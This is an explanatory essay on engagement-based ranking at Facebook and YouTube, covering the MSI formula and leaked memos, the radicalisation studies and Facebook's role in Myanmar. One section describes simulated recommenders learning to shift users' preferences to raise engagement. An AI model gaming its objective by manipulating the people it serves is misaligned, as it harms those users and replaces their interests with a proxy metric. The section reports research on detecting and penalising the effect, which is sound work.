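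The change worked by Facebook's own business measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the site, but comments fell more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

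### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was doing best. His example, a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's videos, self-care articles and animal stories were doing poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

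Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and he was judging mostly from his own company's numbers. But Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in a memo warning of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In other memos, researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

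That finding about reshares is a correlation. People may pass on shocking material under any ranking, so it doesn't show how much of the problem the new weights caused, but it does explain why rewarding predicted reshares so heavily was risky.

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties in several countries. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and put this down to the ranking change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed to try to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

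This evidence is testimony rather than measurement. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has become more hostile has reason to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a count by an outside firm, Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% over 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking change, and the clashes alone could explain much of the rise.

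Still, interviews were a sensible way to look for this effect, because A/B tests on a small share of users miss changes in what people post.

### Recommended groups and the test account

Two other internal findings often come up alongside MSI, although they concern the separate software that suggests groups and pages to join. The earlier one comes from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a Facebook sociologist, which Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) describe in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Lee had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools".

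Facebook could see which button people had pressed to join, so the 64% figure is probably accurate about how they joined. It does not measure how many of them would have found the groups anyway through friends or search, how many people joined in total, or how membership affected their opinions.

The later finding came from a sock-puppet audit that Facebook ran on itself in 2019. A researcher set up an account for a fictitious woman called Carol and used it to follow what the company classed as high-quality conservative pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes the internal study, which found polarising recommendations after one day and conspiracy recommendations after two, including groups devoted to QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump was secretly fighting a cabal of paedophiles. The account joined none of these groups, but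 within a week its feed was full of groups and pages that broke Facebook's rules.

The researcher controlled what Carol's account clicked on, so the account can't have sought out this material. That makes the test good evidence about the software, but like any audit that uses fake accounts, it can't show how many real users got such suggestions.

In 2020, Facebook introduced a policy of not recommending political groups in the United States, at first temporarily. Meta (2023), answering written questions from the US Senate, said it had kept the policy and extended it worldwide in early 2021. The policy did not work at first. In January 2021, the Citizen Browser panel found that Facebook was still recommending political groups. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) reports that political groups made up almost a quarter of the 100 groups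 most often suggested to Trump voters on the panel, and half of the top ten. Facebook said it was investigating.

### The downstream term

Facebook's data scientists had traced much of the trouble with reshares to one part of the News Feed formula, "downstream MSI". This term predicted what other people would do with a post later, as it passed along a chain of reshares, and raised the post in the viewer's feed based on that prediction. The other terms predicted what the viewer would do with the post.

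Such a term can outweigh the viewer's own likely comments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer has a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on a post. At 30 points a comment, that adds 0.3 to the score. Suppose the viewer also has a 2% chance of resharing the post, and that a reshare would lead to five significant comments among the people who then see it. That adds 0.02 × 5 × 30, or 3 points, ten times as much. The viewer can therefore be shown a post they have no wish to comment on because it could start an argument among other people.

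In early tests, weakening the downstream term for posts about civic affairs and health reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020 and was making similar ones in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects and places. After briefing Zuckerberg in April 2020, she wrote to colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She said he was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

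Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for how much the wider change would have reduced engagement. But Stepanov's note shows that maintaining MSI took priority. MSI had begun as a means of making Facebook better for people, yet by 2020 a proposal to make the feed less false and divisive had to avoid reducing MSI. Brian Boland, a former Facebook vice-president, told CBS News that Zuckerberg "chose to stick with the growth side of the business".

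Such fixes also met objections unrelated to engagement. In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the team responsible for the News Feed's integrity, had backed a proposal called "Sparing Sharing" to reduce the influence of the most active users. Under Facebook's metrics, a user who reacted to 1,500 posts had more influence on the ranking than one who reacted to 15. The most active accounts were also far more partisan than average. Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, worried that the proposal would penalise publishers that simply had enthusiastic followers. According to people who heard him at the time, he gave the example of Girl Scouts promoting their cookies.

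Zuckerberg approved Sparing Sharing at a fifth of its proposed strength. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that Facebook was also cautious because many such measures would hit conservative publishers harder in the United States, where the far right had the larger network of accounts and publishers. Republicans were already accusing Facebook of bias. Uribe agreed that this was the effect in the United States but said the opposite was true in other countries.

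### The angry reaction

Facebook also changed how much weight it gave to emoji reactions, and in this case there is some record of the harm. In their *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced the weights through the leaked documents.

| Date | "Angry", compared with a like | "Love" and "sad", compared with a like |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
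| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook set the high starting weight to revive interaction, reasoning that someone who picks an emoji feels more strongly than someone who taps "like". In 2017 it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". One employee had warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality news, civic misinformation and anti-vaccine posts.

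Staff proposed treating the reactions differently that year, but at the last minute managers dropped a plan to do so worldwide. Employees also made a reasonable case against the change, pointing out that anger is a core human emotion and that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

Facebook had a separate system for demoting harmful posts, and the boosts could outweigh its demotions. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Halving such a post's score still left it more than a million times the average, so a demoted post could stay at the top of the feed.

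When Facebook finally stopped counting angry reactions, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus don't say how large the reductions were, but the result suggests that such fixes didn't always reduce engagement.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the *Post*'s emphasis on anger, because "love" had the same weight as "angry" for most of the period and was used far more. According to a 2020 document, people left 11 billion "love" reactions a week and 429 million "angry" ones, so "love" contributed about 26 times as many points. This is a fair correction to the claim that Facebook built its feed around rage. It is a weaker defence of the weight given to "angry", because angry reactions clustered on a small set of bad posts, and a total across all posts is a poor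 guide to what happened to those.

Comments may have been the larger problem. Facebook also cut the weight on a reshare to 1.5 in 2020, but Narayanan notes that the weight on comments stayed high. He suspects this gave publishers even more reason to provoke arguments, but says nobody outside Facebook can confirm it without newer documents.

### How the public found out

Outsiders had suspected some of this for years. In 2018 Frédéric Filloux, editor of the newsletter *Monday Note*, warned that giving more weight to groups "could backfire terribly", The Markup later reported. An outside report from 2019, cited by Nieman Lab (2021), found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen since the change and that angry reactions dominated many pages. But outsiders could count only public reactions and did not know the weights Facebook used to rank posts.

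Horwitz and Seetharaman revealed the 2016 presentation in May 2020. The rest came from Frances Haugen, a data scientist who secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving Facebook in May 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on them that September, more than three and a half years after the ranking change. Haugen identified herself publicly in a television interview on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

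Haugen's lawyers also filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. One alleged that Facebook had misled investors by saying it prioritised meaningful interactions while knowing that the ranking promoted misinformation and division. According to ABC News (2021), Haugen told senators that employees' bonuses were tied to MSI. Meta later told the Senate that performance reviews were "holistic" and did not depend on any single metric.

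### Facebook's reply

Facebook denied that it had knowingly traded its users' welfare for profit. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg said the company had made the MSI change expecting people to spend less time on Facebook, and asked whether a firm that put profits first would do that. He called the idea that Facebook pushed anger for money "deeply illogical", saying that its income comes from advertisers, who don't want their ads beside angry posts. He also asked why polarisation was rising in the United States while it stayed flat or fell in many countries that used social media just as heavily.

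In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Nick Clegg (2021), Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations from the documents to make hard questions look as if they had one right answer. He argued that some of the fixes researchers propose do more harm than good, so the company can reject one without ignoring the research. Zuckerberg added that companies will stop studying their own effects if doing so hurts them.

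Much of this is persuasive. American polarisation began rising decades before Facebook existed, so a ranking change in 2018 can't have started it. Staff whose job was to find problems wrote most of the leaked memos, and Haugen and the reporters then selected from those memos. The warning about research is also reasonable, since a company that had never asked Polish parties about their posts would have had no record of their answers to leak.

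The argument about time spent is weaker. Facebook was worried in 2017 about falling interaction and designed MSI to raise it, so it could have had a business motive for the change even if viewing time fell. In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) reported that changes it had already made, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) put that at roughly 5% of total time. In 2023, Meta told the Senate that the 2018 change had caused the same 50-million-hour cut. Facebook did accept a real loss of viewing time, but most or all of that reduction happened before the new ranking.

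In their memos, Facebook's data scientists had written about harmful side effects, which one of them called "an increasing liability". Zuckerberg was also answering a stronger charge, which they had not made, that someone had set out to make people angry.

### Political content since 2021

In August 2021, shortly before the leak, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. Users had said in surveys that they wanted less politics. Lars Backstrom, by then a vice-president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of engagement-based ranking outweighed the benefits. The change was close to what the integrity staff had asked for a year and a half earlier, though it applied only to some subjects.

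Meta limited political content for more than three years, until January 2025, when Kaplan, newly promoted to head of global affairs, announced that the company would bring it back on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. He called the earlier approach "pretty blunt", because it had reduced politics for people who wanted it as well as for those who didn't. Facebook now treats political posts from accounts a user follows much like any other post, and ranks them using signals such as what that user likes and views. Its ranking therefore again includes the personal predictions that Backstrom had judged unsuitable for politics in 2021.

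## YouTube's watch-time goal and the radicalisation dispute

Facebook's formula gave points to several kinds of interaction, whereas YouTube, which Google owns, built its recommendations mainly around watch time. By 2018 critics were arguing that the watch-time goal led viewers towards extreme political videos. Researchers have since tested this claim repeatedly, and most of their evidence counts against its strongest form. They know much less about the years before 2019, when critics first made the claim.

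### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click on. A viewer who left after ten seconds counted as much as one who stayed to the end, so uploaders used misleading titles and thumbnails. In March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching. Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20%. The company kept the change and set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

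Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe the system YouTube was using by then. As on Facebook, one model picks out candidates and another ranks them. The ranking model predicts how many seconds of viewing YouTube can expect each time it displays a video's thumbnail:

expected watch time = P(click) × average seconds watched after a click

To estimate this, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Normally every example counts once, and the model estimates the odds of a click. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog's derivation of the method, gives the weights YouTube used instead. An ignored thumbnail still counts once, but a clicked one counts as many times as the number of seconds the user then watched. The estimated odds are therefore the total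 seconds watched divided by the number of times people ignored the video. Because people ignore most thumbnails, this is close to the average seconds watched per display.

For example, suppose YouTube displays two videos 1,000 times each:

| | Clicks | Seconds watched per click | Click rate | Odds the model learns | True seconds per display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 100 | 20 | 10% | 2.2 | 2 |
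| Honest title | 40 | 300 | 4% | 12.5 | 12 |

Ranking by clicks puts the clickbait video first, while ranking by watch time gives the honest video about six times the clickbait's score. Watch time was therefore a better proxy than clicks for what viewers valued, but, like Facebook's points, it did not take content into account.

### The radicalisation charge

Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, became the best-known critic to come from inside the company. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) summarises a former employee's account that the system promoted problematic videos because they were more engaging, and that the company rebuffed internal attempts to fix this.

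Zeynep Tufekci, who had noticed the missing Ferguson posts on Facebook, made the charge famous in a *New York Times* article in March 2018. After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube suggested videos featuring white supremacists and Holocaust deniers. When she watched videos of Bernie Sanders, it suggested left-wing conspiracy theories, including the claim that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. She wrote that YouTube may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

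Critics called this pattern a rabbit hole. The user's reaction to each recommendation prompts the next, and the recommendations on a single theme grow more and more similar. In the political version, the videos also become more extreme. The theory is plausible, since a viewer interested in a subject may well spend longer watching a more sensational video about it. But, as with the Ferguson posts, Tufekci could report only on her own recommendations.

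In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that watch time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by 50%, and then that watch time from "non-subscribed recommendations" had fallen by 70%. The second figure excludes recommendations from channels a user already subscribes to, which is an important omission. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, note that nobody outside the company had checked either claim against records of what people watched.

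### What viewers watched

The first large study seemed to support the critics. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected 72 million comments on 349 channels. Some channels were mainstream media, and the rest fell into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discussed contentious subjects such as race and IQ. "Alt-lite" channels flirted with white-supremacist ideas while disowning them, and "alt-right" channels endorsed ideas such as a whites-only state.

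People who had at first commented only on channels in the two milder groups consistently went on to comment on alt-right channels, where they made up a significant share of the commenters. Far fewer people made the same move from mainstream media channels. Of 900 comments that the researchers checked by hand, only five criticised the video, so commenting is a reasonable sign of sympathy. This is good evidence that some people moved towards the extreme over the years, but it doesn't show why.

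Ribeiro and colleagues collected two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who follows five in a row at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, about one simulated user in 25 came across an alt-right channel through YouTube's lists of related channels, compared with about one in 2,000 through recommended videos. The researchers declined to make "bold claims" about the algorithm because they had collected the recommendations without any viewing history and could not recover recommendations from earlier years.

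In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) used a better record of what people watched, the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans on YouTube and elsewhere from January 2016 to December 2019. If recommendations were driving people to the far right, viewers should mostly have reached far-right videos from other YouTube videos, and should have watched more of them as a session went on.

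Of the views of far-right videos, 36% came directly after another YouTube video, 8% came from YouTube's homepage, which also shows recommendations, and 41% came from other websites. For mainstream left-leaning channels, 40% of views came directly after another YouTube video. In sessions of 20 videos or more, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the beginning. Far-right viewers were about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right sites outside YouTube.

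Most of this period came before the 2019 change, so that change alone can't explain why researchers have found so little sign of a rabbit hole. But the study had gaps. It recorded what people clicked on but not what YouTube offered them, it missed viewing on phones, and 80% of sessions consisted of a single video. Comparing the start and end of one evening would also miss a shift in someone's tastes over several months. The number of people who mainly watched far-right channels fell slightly after a peak in late 2016, while the far right's share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. Recommendations could have contributed to that deeper involvement, or committed viewers could have sought out more themselves.

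### A small and resentful audience

Chen and colleagues filled one of these gaps by also recording recommendations. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans ran a browser extension that copied those shown beside each video they watched. The researchers sorted channels into mainstream, "alternative" (such as Joe Rogan's and Steven Crowder's), extremist and other. They also had many participants' earlier survey answers about their attitudes to women and to black Americans.

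About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. But 0.6% of participants, equivalent to seven people in this sample, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The heaviest viewers tended to be people who were already hostile to women in 2018. The researchers' model predicted that a person with the lowest score for hostile sexism would spend 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels, and a person with the highest score 383 minutes.

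They then counted rabbit holes, which they defined strictly as cases where a participant followed a recommendation from a less extreme type of channel to an alternative or extremist video, while not subscribed to the video's channel or any other of its type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants. For extremist channels alone, it happened to 1% of participants.

A rate of 1% is far too low to support a claim that YouTube was radicalising its audience as a whole. But if the same rate held across YouTube's roughly 250 million American users, it would mean about 2.5 million people in five months, most of whom presumably watched one unpleasant video and no others. The estimate is also based on only about a dozen participants, so the true rate could easily be half or double 1%.

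The strict definition also excludes many recommendations shown to people who were already interested. When participants watched an alternative video, 48% of the recommendations beside it led to other alternative videos, and for extremist videos, 41% led to other extremist ones. Chen and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound and say the people most open to such material may have been radicalised before 2019. The prior survey answers can't show whether this happened, because they date from 2018, when the old system had been running for years.

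### What happens when an account follows every recommendation

Studies with artificial accounts have found more cause for concern. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 such accounts. Each account watched 100 videos of a single political leaning for 30 seconds each, then opened one more video and followed the top "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

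The recommendations leaned the same way as each account's viewing history. For accounts trained on very right-wing videos, the first video on the homepage was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time. As the accounts followed recommendations from one video to the next, the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% to 2.5% by the tenth video. About 36% of the accounts came across at least one such channel.

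The videos themselves hardly became more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average matching video shown to the very right-wing accounts moved from 0.77 to 0.79. In a 2022 preprint, the team had reported a move from 0.78 to 0.83 and concluded that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". In the published paper, they found no meaningful increase, so the preprint's title is misleading about the final result.

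Even the rise in problematic channels doesn't show that recommendations made anyone's viewing worse, because a real person with the same history might have chosen something more extreme. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, including as many heavy viewers of far-right channels as they could find, and had four automated accounts replay the first 60 videos of each history. One account then watched the next 60 videos from the person's history. The other three picked their next 60 from the recommendations. One always took the top recommendation, another chose at random from the sidebar, and the last chose at random from the homepage.

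On average, the three accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the one that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrists but large for the heaviest far-right viewers, because the recommendations were more moderate than what those viewers went on to choose. Ribeiro, whose earlier comment study had seemed to support the radicalisation theory, was a co-author. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes him as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random "probably would consume less radical content".

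The same team tested whether YouTube keeps recommending videos that match people's old interests after those interests change. When an account switched from a far-right viewing history to a moderate one, far-right videos disappeared from its sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. A few remained on the homepage until the test ended after 90 videos.

The two sets of results can both be true of the same feed because they use different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared the recommendations with a politically neutral feed and found them slanted towards the user's side. The counterfactual-bot study compared them with the user's own choices and found them milder. Haroon and colleagues also found that homepages were less one-sided than the videos they had used for training. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), Ribeiro and two co-authors used a simulation to explain the remaining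 gap. A system can offer niche videos to an account that accepts everything, but real users mostly ignore those videos, which leads the system to offer fewer.

The bot experiment is the strongest evidence that YouTube's recommendations after 2019 did not, on average, pull people to extremes. It provides little evidence about how the far-right viewers developed their tastes. Their histories date from October 2021 to December 2022, and recommendations may have shaped their choices for years beforehand. Hosseinmardi and colleagues accept that nobody outside YouTube can rebuild the older system to test it. *Systematic review* concluded in 2022 that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". That is still a fair summary of what is possible on YouTube, but the later studies show that it was uncommon.

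### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

All of these studies measured viewing. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both viewing and opinions in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose from four recommendations, up to four times. For some participants, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched, and for others, three did.

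The extra slant changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowering it among conservatives' choices by 12. Opinions barely moved, and most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The largest exception was an effect of 0.05 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), among moderates who started with a conservative video about the minimum wage, and it appeared in only one of the experiments. The samples were large enough to detect average shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04, so the weak results aren't simply due to small samples.

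The fourth experiment tested rabbit holes directly by showing participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became steadily more so. Liu and colleagues had to construct these series because the recommendations they had collected from YouTube led from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones. Across all four experiments, they found no substantial effect on political attitudes.

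Participants watched for 23 minutes on average. The median in persuasion experiments is under two minutes, but 23 minutes is still very short compared with years of daily use. The researchers chose ordinary policy issues, partly because it would be unethical to steer people towards white nationalism or vaccine conspiracies. An average over thousands of people also can't rule out a strong effect on a few. The experiments are strong evidence against mass persuasion by a single evening's recommendations, but only weak evidence against slow change in a small, susceptible group.

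### Could a recommender learn to change its users?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by learning what users like or by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. If people with extreme views are more predictable, the system may learn to make users' views more extreme, although no engineer intended this and the software has no representation of politics.

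The argument depends on whether the system is trained to maximise only the next view or the total over a longer period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user watches half of the varied videos that YouTube recommends, but only 30% of those about one obsessive theme. After three recommendations on that theme, the user acquires a taste for it and watches 80%. Over ten recommendations, the varied feed gets an average of 5 views. The obsessive feed gets 0.9 from the first three and 5.6 from the other seven, or 6.5 in all. A system that maximises only the next view never starts on the theme, because 30% is less than 50%. A system that maximises the total over all ten could learn to recommend it, because 6.5 is more than 5.

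The ranking method in the 2016 paper is short-sighted because it predicts the viewing that follows from one display. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that builds up over time, can account for later effects. Google researchers led by Minmin Chen reported in 2018 that YouTube was already using such a recommender, so the concern is not purely hypothetical.

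So far, researchers have shown the effect only in simulations. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that even short-sighted training can produce it. They added an outer round of training that repeatedly copied the most successful versions of a system. In a toy recommendation task, this favoured versions that changed their simulated users. Swapping the systems between groups of users reduced the problem, because a system no longer benefited from the changes it had caused.

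In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning recommender on simulated users whose tastes responded to what they saw. The recommender learned to shift those tastes in ways that raised engagement. The researchers then showed that they could estimate such shifts from past behaviour and penalise them during training while keeping engagement fairly high.

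In both papers the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The simulations therefore show that an incentive to change people can exist and that standard training methods can find it, but not that real people are as easy to change as the simulated users. Nobody has shown that a deployed recommender learned to change its users.

Sceptics reply that the theory is armchair reasoning, which people repeat with far more confidence than the data allow. A company's wish for more watch time doesn't mean that its software has found a way to alter anyone's character. A further, technical objection is that the effect of one recommendation on a person's tastes six months later is tiny compared with that of everything else in their life, so a system would have trouble learning from it, even with billions of examples.

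The YouTube studies fit the sceptics' view better than Russell's. The recommender offered its most extreme users milder videos than they chose, which would be unlikely if it had learned to make people extreme. But those studies looked for political extremes, and a person can become more predictable without becoming more political, for instance by watching only chess videos. To test the broader claim, a platform would have to randomly assign people to a short-sighted or a far-sighted recommender for many months and compare how their tastes changed. No platform is known to have published such an experiment.

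## Facebook in Myanmar before and during the 2017 violence

In 2017, Myanmar's army and civilians who joined it drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority from the west of the country, into Bangladesh. Facebook has admitted that it did too little to stop people using its site to incite violence there. It is harder to establish whether Facebook's ranking made the violence worse, because nobody collected the kind of evidence that researchers gathered on YouTube's recommendations using volunteers' browsing records and artificial accounts.

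The army began its main "clearance operations" on 25 August 2017, after a Rohingya insurgent group attacked police and army posts. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), that Myanmar had committed genocide. Keitner (2026), in *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, notes that this was the first time the court had found a state responsible for committing genocide. The court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. Myanmar says it was fighting terrorism.

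### How Facebook became the internet

In 2012 only about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The Reuters journalist Steve Stecklow reported in *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (2018) that the government then opened the phone market to foreign companies, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Millions of people first got online by buying a smartphone, and they used Facebook more than any other application.

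By 2018 an estimated 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used Facebook (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar*, 2018). Rohingya plaintiffs in the United States allege that the company arranged for phone sellers to preinstall the app. Marzuki Darusman, who led a United Nations inquiry into the violence, said that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media" (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). Many users therefore had little experience of other online sources where they could check a rumour.

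### Monks, nationalists and the army

Hatred of the Rohingya was much older than Facebook. A 1982 law left most of them without citizenship, and the state restricted their movement, marriages and births. In 2012, when hardly anyone in the country was online, violence in Rakhine State displaced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya.

As Facebook spread, Buddhist nationalists used it to reach a wider audience. In July 2014 the best known of them, the monk Ashin Wirathu, shared a false claim that a Muslim teashop owner in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist employee. Two people died in the riots that followed, and the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook.

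The army ran a larger operation, much of it in secret. In *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar's Military* (2018), Paul Mozur of the *New York Times* reported that as many as 700 people worked on it. They set up pages that appeared to be about pop stars, models or the news, built a following, and then used the pages to spread propaganda. *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (*The Star*, 2024) reports that UN investigators later examined 43 pages and found clear evidence that the army had secretly organised the campaign.

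The International Court of Justice examined the same network. In *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*, Solomon (2026) reports that 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech between July and December 2017. Some called the Rohingya animals or described them as a threat to the survival of Buddhism. The army used Facebook openly as well as covertly, and the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers.

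The court treated this campaign as part of the evidence that Myanmar intended genocide. It found that the campaign, together with discriminatory laws, had created "an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". But it rejected the claim that the posts were themselves direct and public incitement to genocide, by 14 votes to one.

### Warnings from 2013 onwards

Stecklow found that people who knew Myanmar had warned Facebook repeatedly, and in person, for almost four years before the main attacks.

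| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker, meets a Facebook vice-president at its headquarters to discuss hate speech against the Rohingya |
| March to December 2014 | Matthew Schissler, a researcher working in Myanmar, tells Facebook staff in a series of calls and messages about false rumours, hate speech and fake accounts |
| March 2015 | Schissler gives a talk at Facebook's headquarters on the site's role in anti-Muslim violence |
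| May 2015 | David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Yangon, tells staff there that Facebook could play the part that radio played in the Rwandan genocide |

Facebook had very few people who could act on these warnings. It had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014, based in Dublin, and two in early 2015. Its software was little help. In 2018 the automatic translation tool turned a call in Burmese to kill Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

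Facebook still relied on local groups to alert it to dangerous messages in September 2017, when chain messages on Messenger warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhists. Zuckerberg later said that Facebook's systems had detected the messages. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter in April 2018 that they had found and reported the messages themselves, after the messages had circulated for days. Zuckerberg apologised for not making their role clear.

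### Three inquiries

The UN carried out the first inquiry. Its investigators interviewed 875 victims and witnesses and studied satellite images, documents and public Facebook posts. In March 2018 the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role". The UN Human Rights Council's final *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) more cautiously described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate. It called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" and held the army primarily responsible for the crimes.

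The investigators had tested Facebook's response themselves by making four reports about a post that called a human rights worker a traitor. Each time, Facebook answered that the post did not break its rules. This is good evidence of poor moderation, though a single case can't show how often moderation failed. The mission did not try to estimate how much violence Facebook had caused, but called for an independent inquiry into the question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

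Facebook had by then commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on social responsibility. BSR worked on the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) between May and September that year, and kept control of its contents although Facebook paid for it. BSR concluded that Facebook had not done enough before 2018, and stressed the users' inexperience with online information, the weak rule of law and a minority of people who wanted to incite violence.

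Facebook accepted the conclusion in a statement, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), writing that "we weren’t doing enough" to keep people from using the site "to foment division and incite offline violence". The admission concerned moderation rather than ranking. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the assessment "anodyne" and disputed press accounts that described it as a confession.

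Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concludes that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted anti-Rohingya content and that the company "substantially contributed" to the abuses. The report draws on interviews, including with Rohingya refugees, and on the internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked.

Amnesty describes a 2014 campaign against hate speech in which Facebook and local activists created stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which people could post under hateful material. The activists soon noticed that the stickers seemed to be spreading the posts further, because the ranking counted each sticker as engagement. This is plausible, but it rests on the activists' observations, and nobody has published figures on how much extra reach the posts received.

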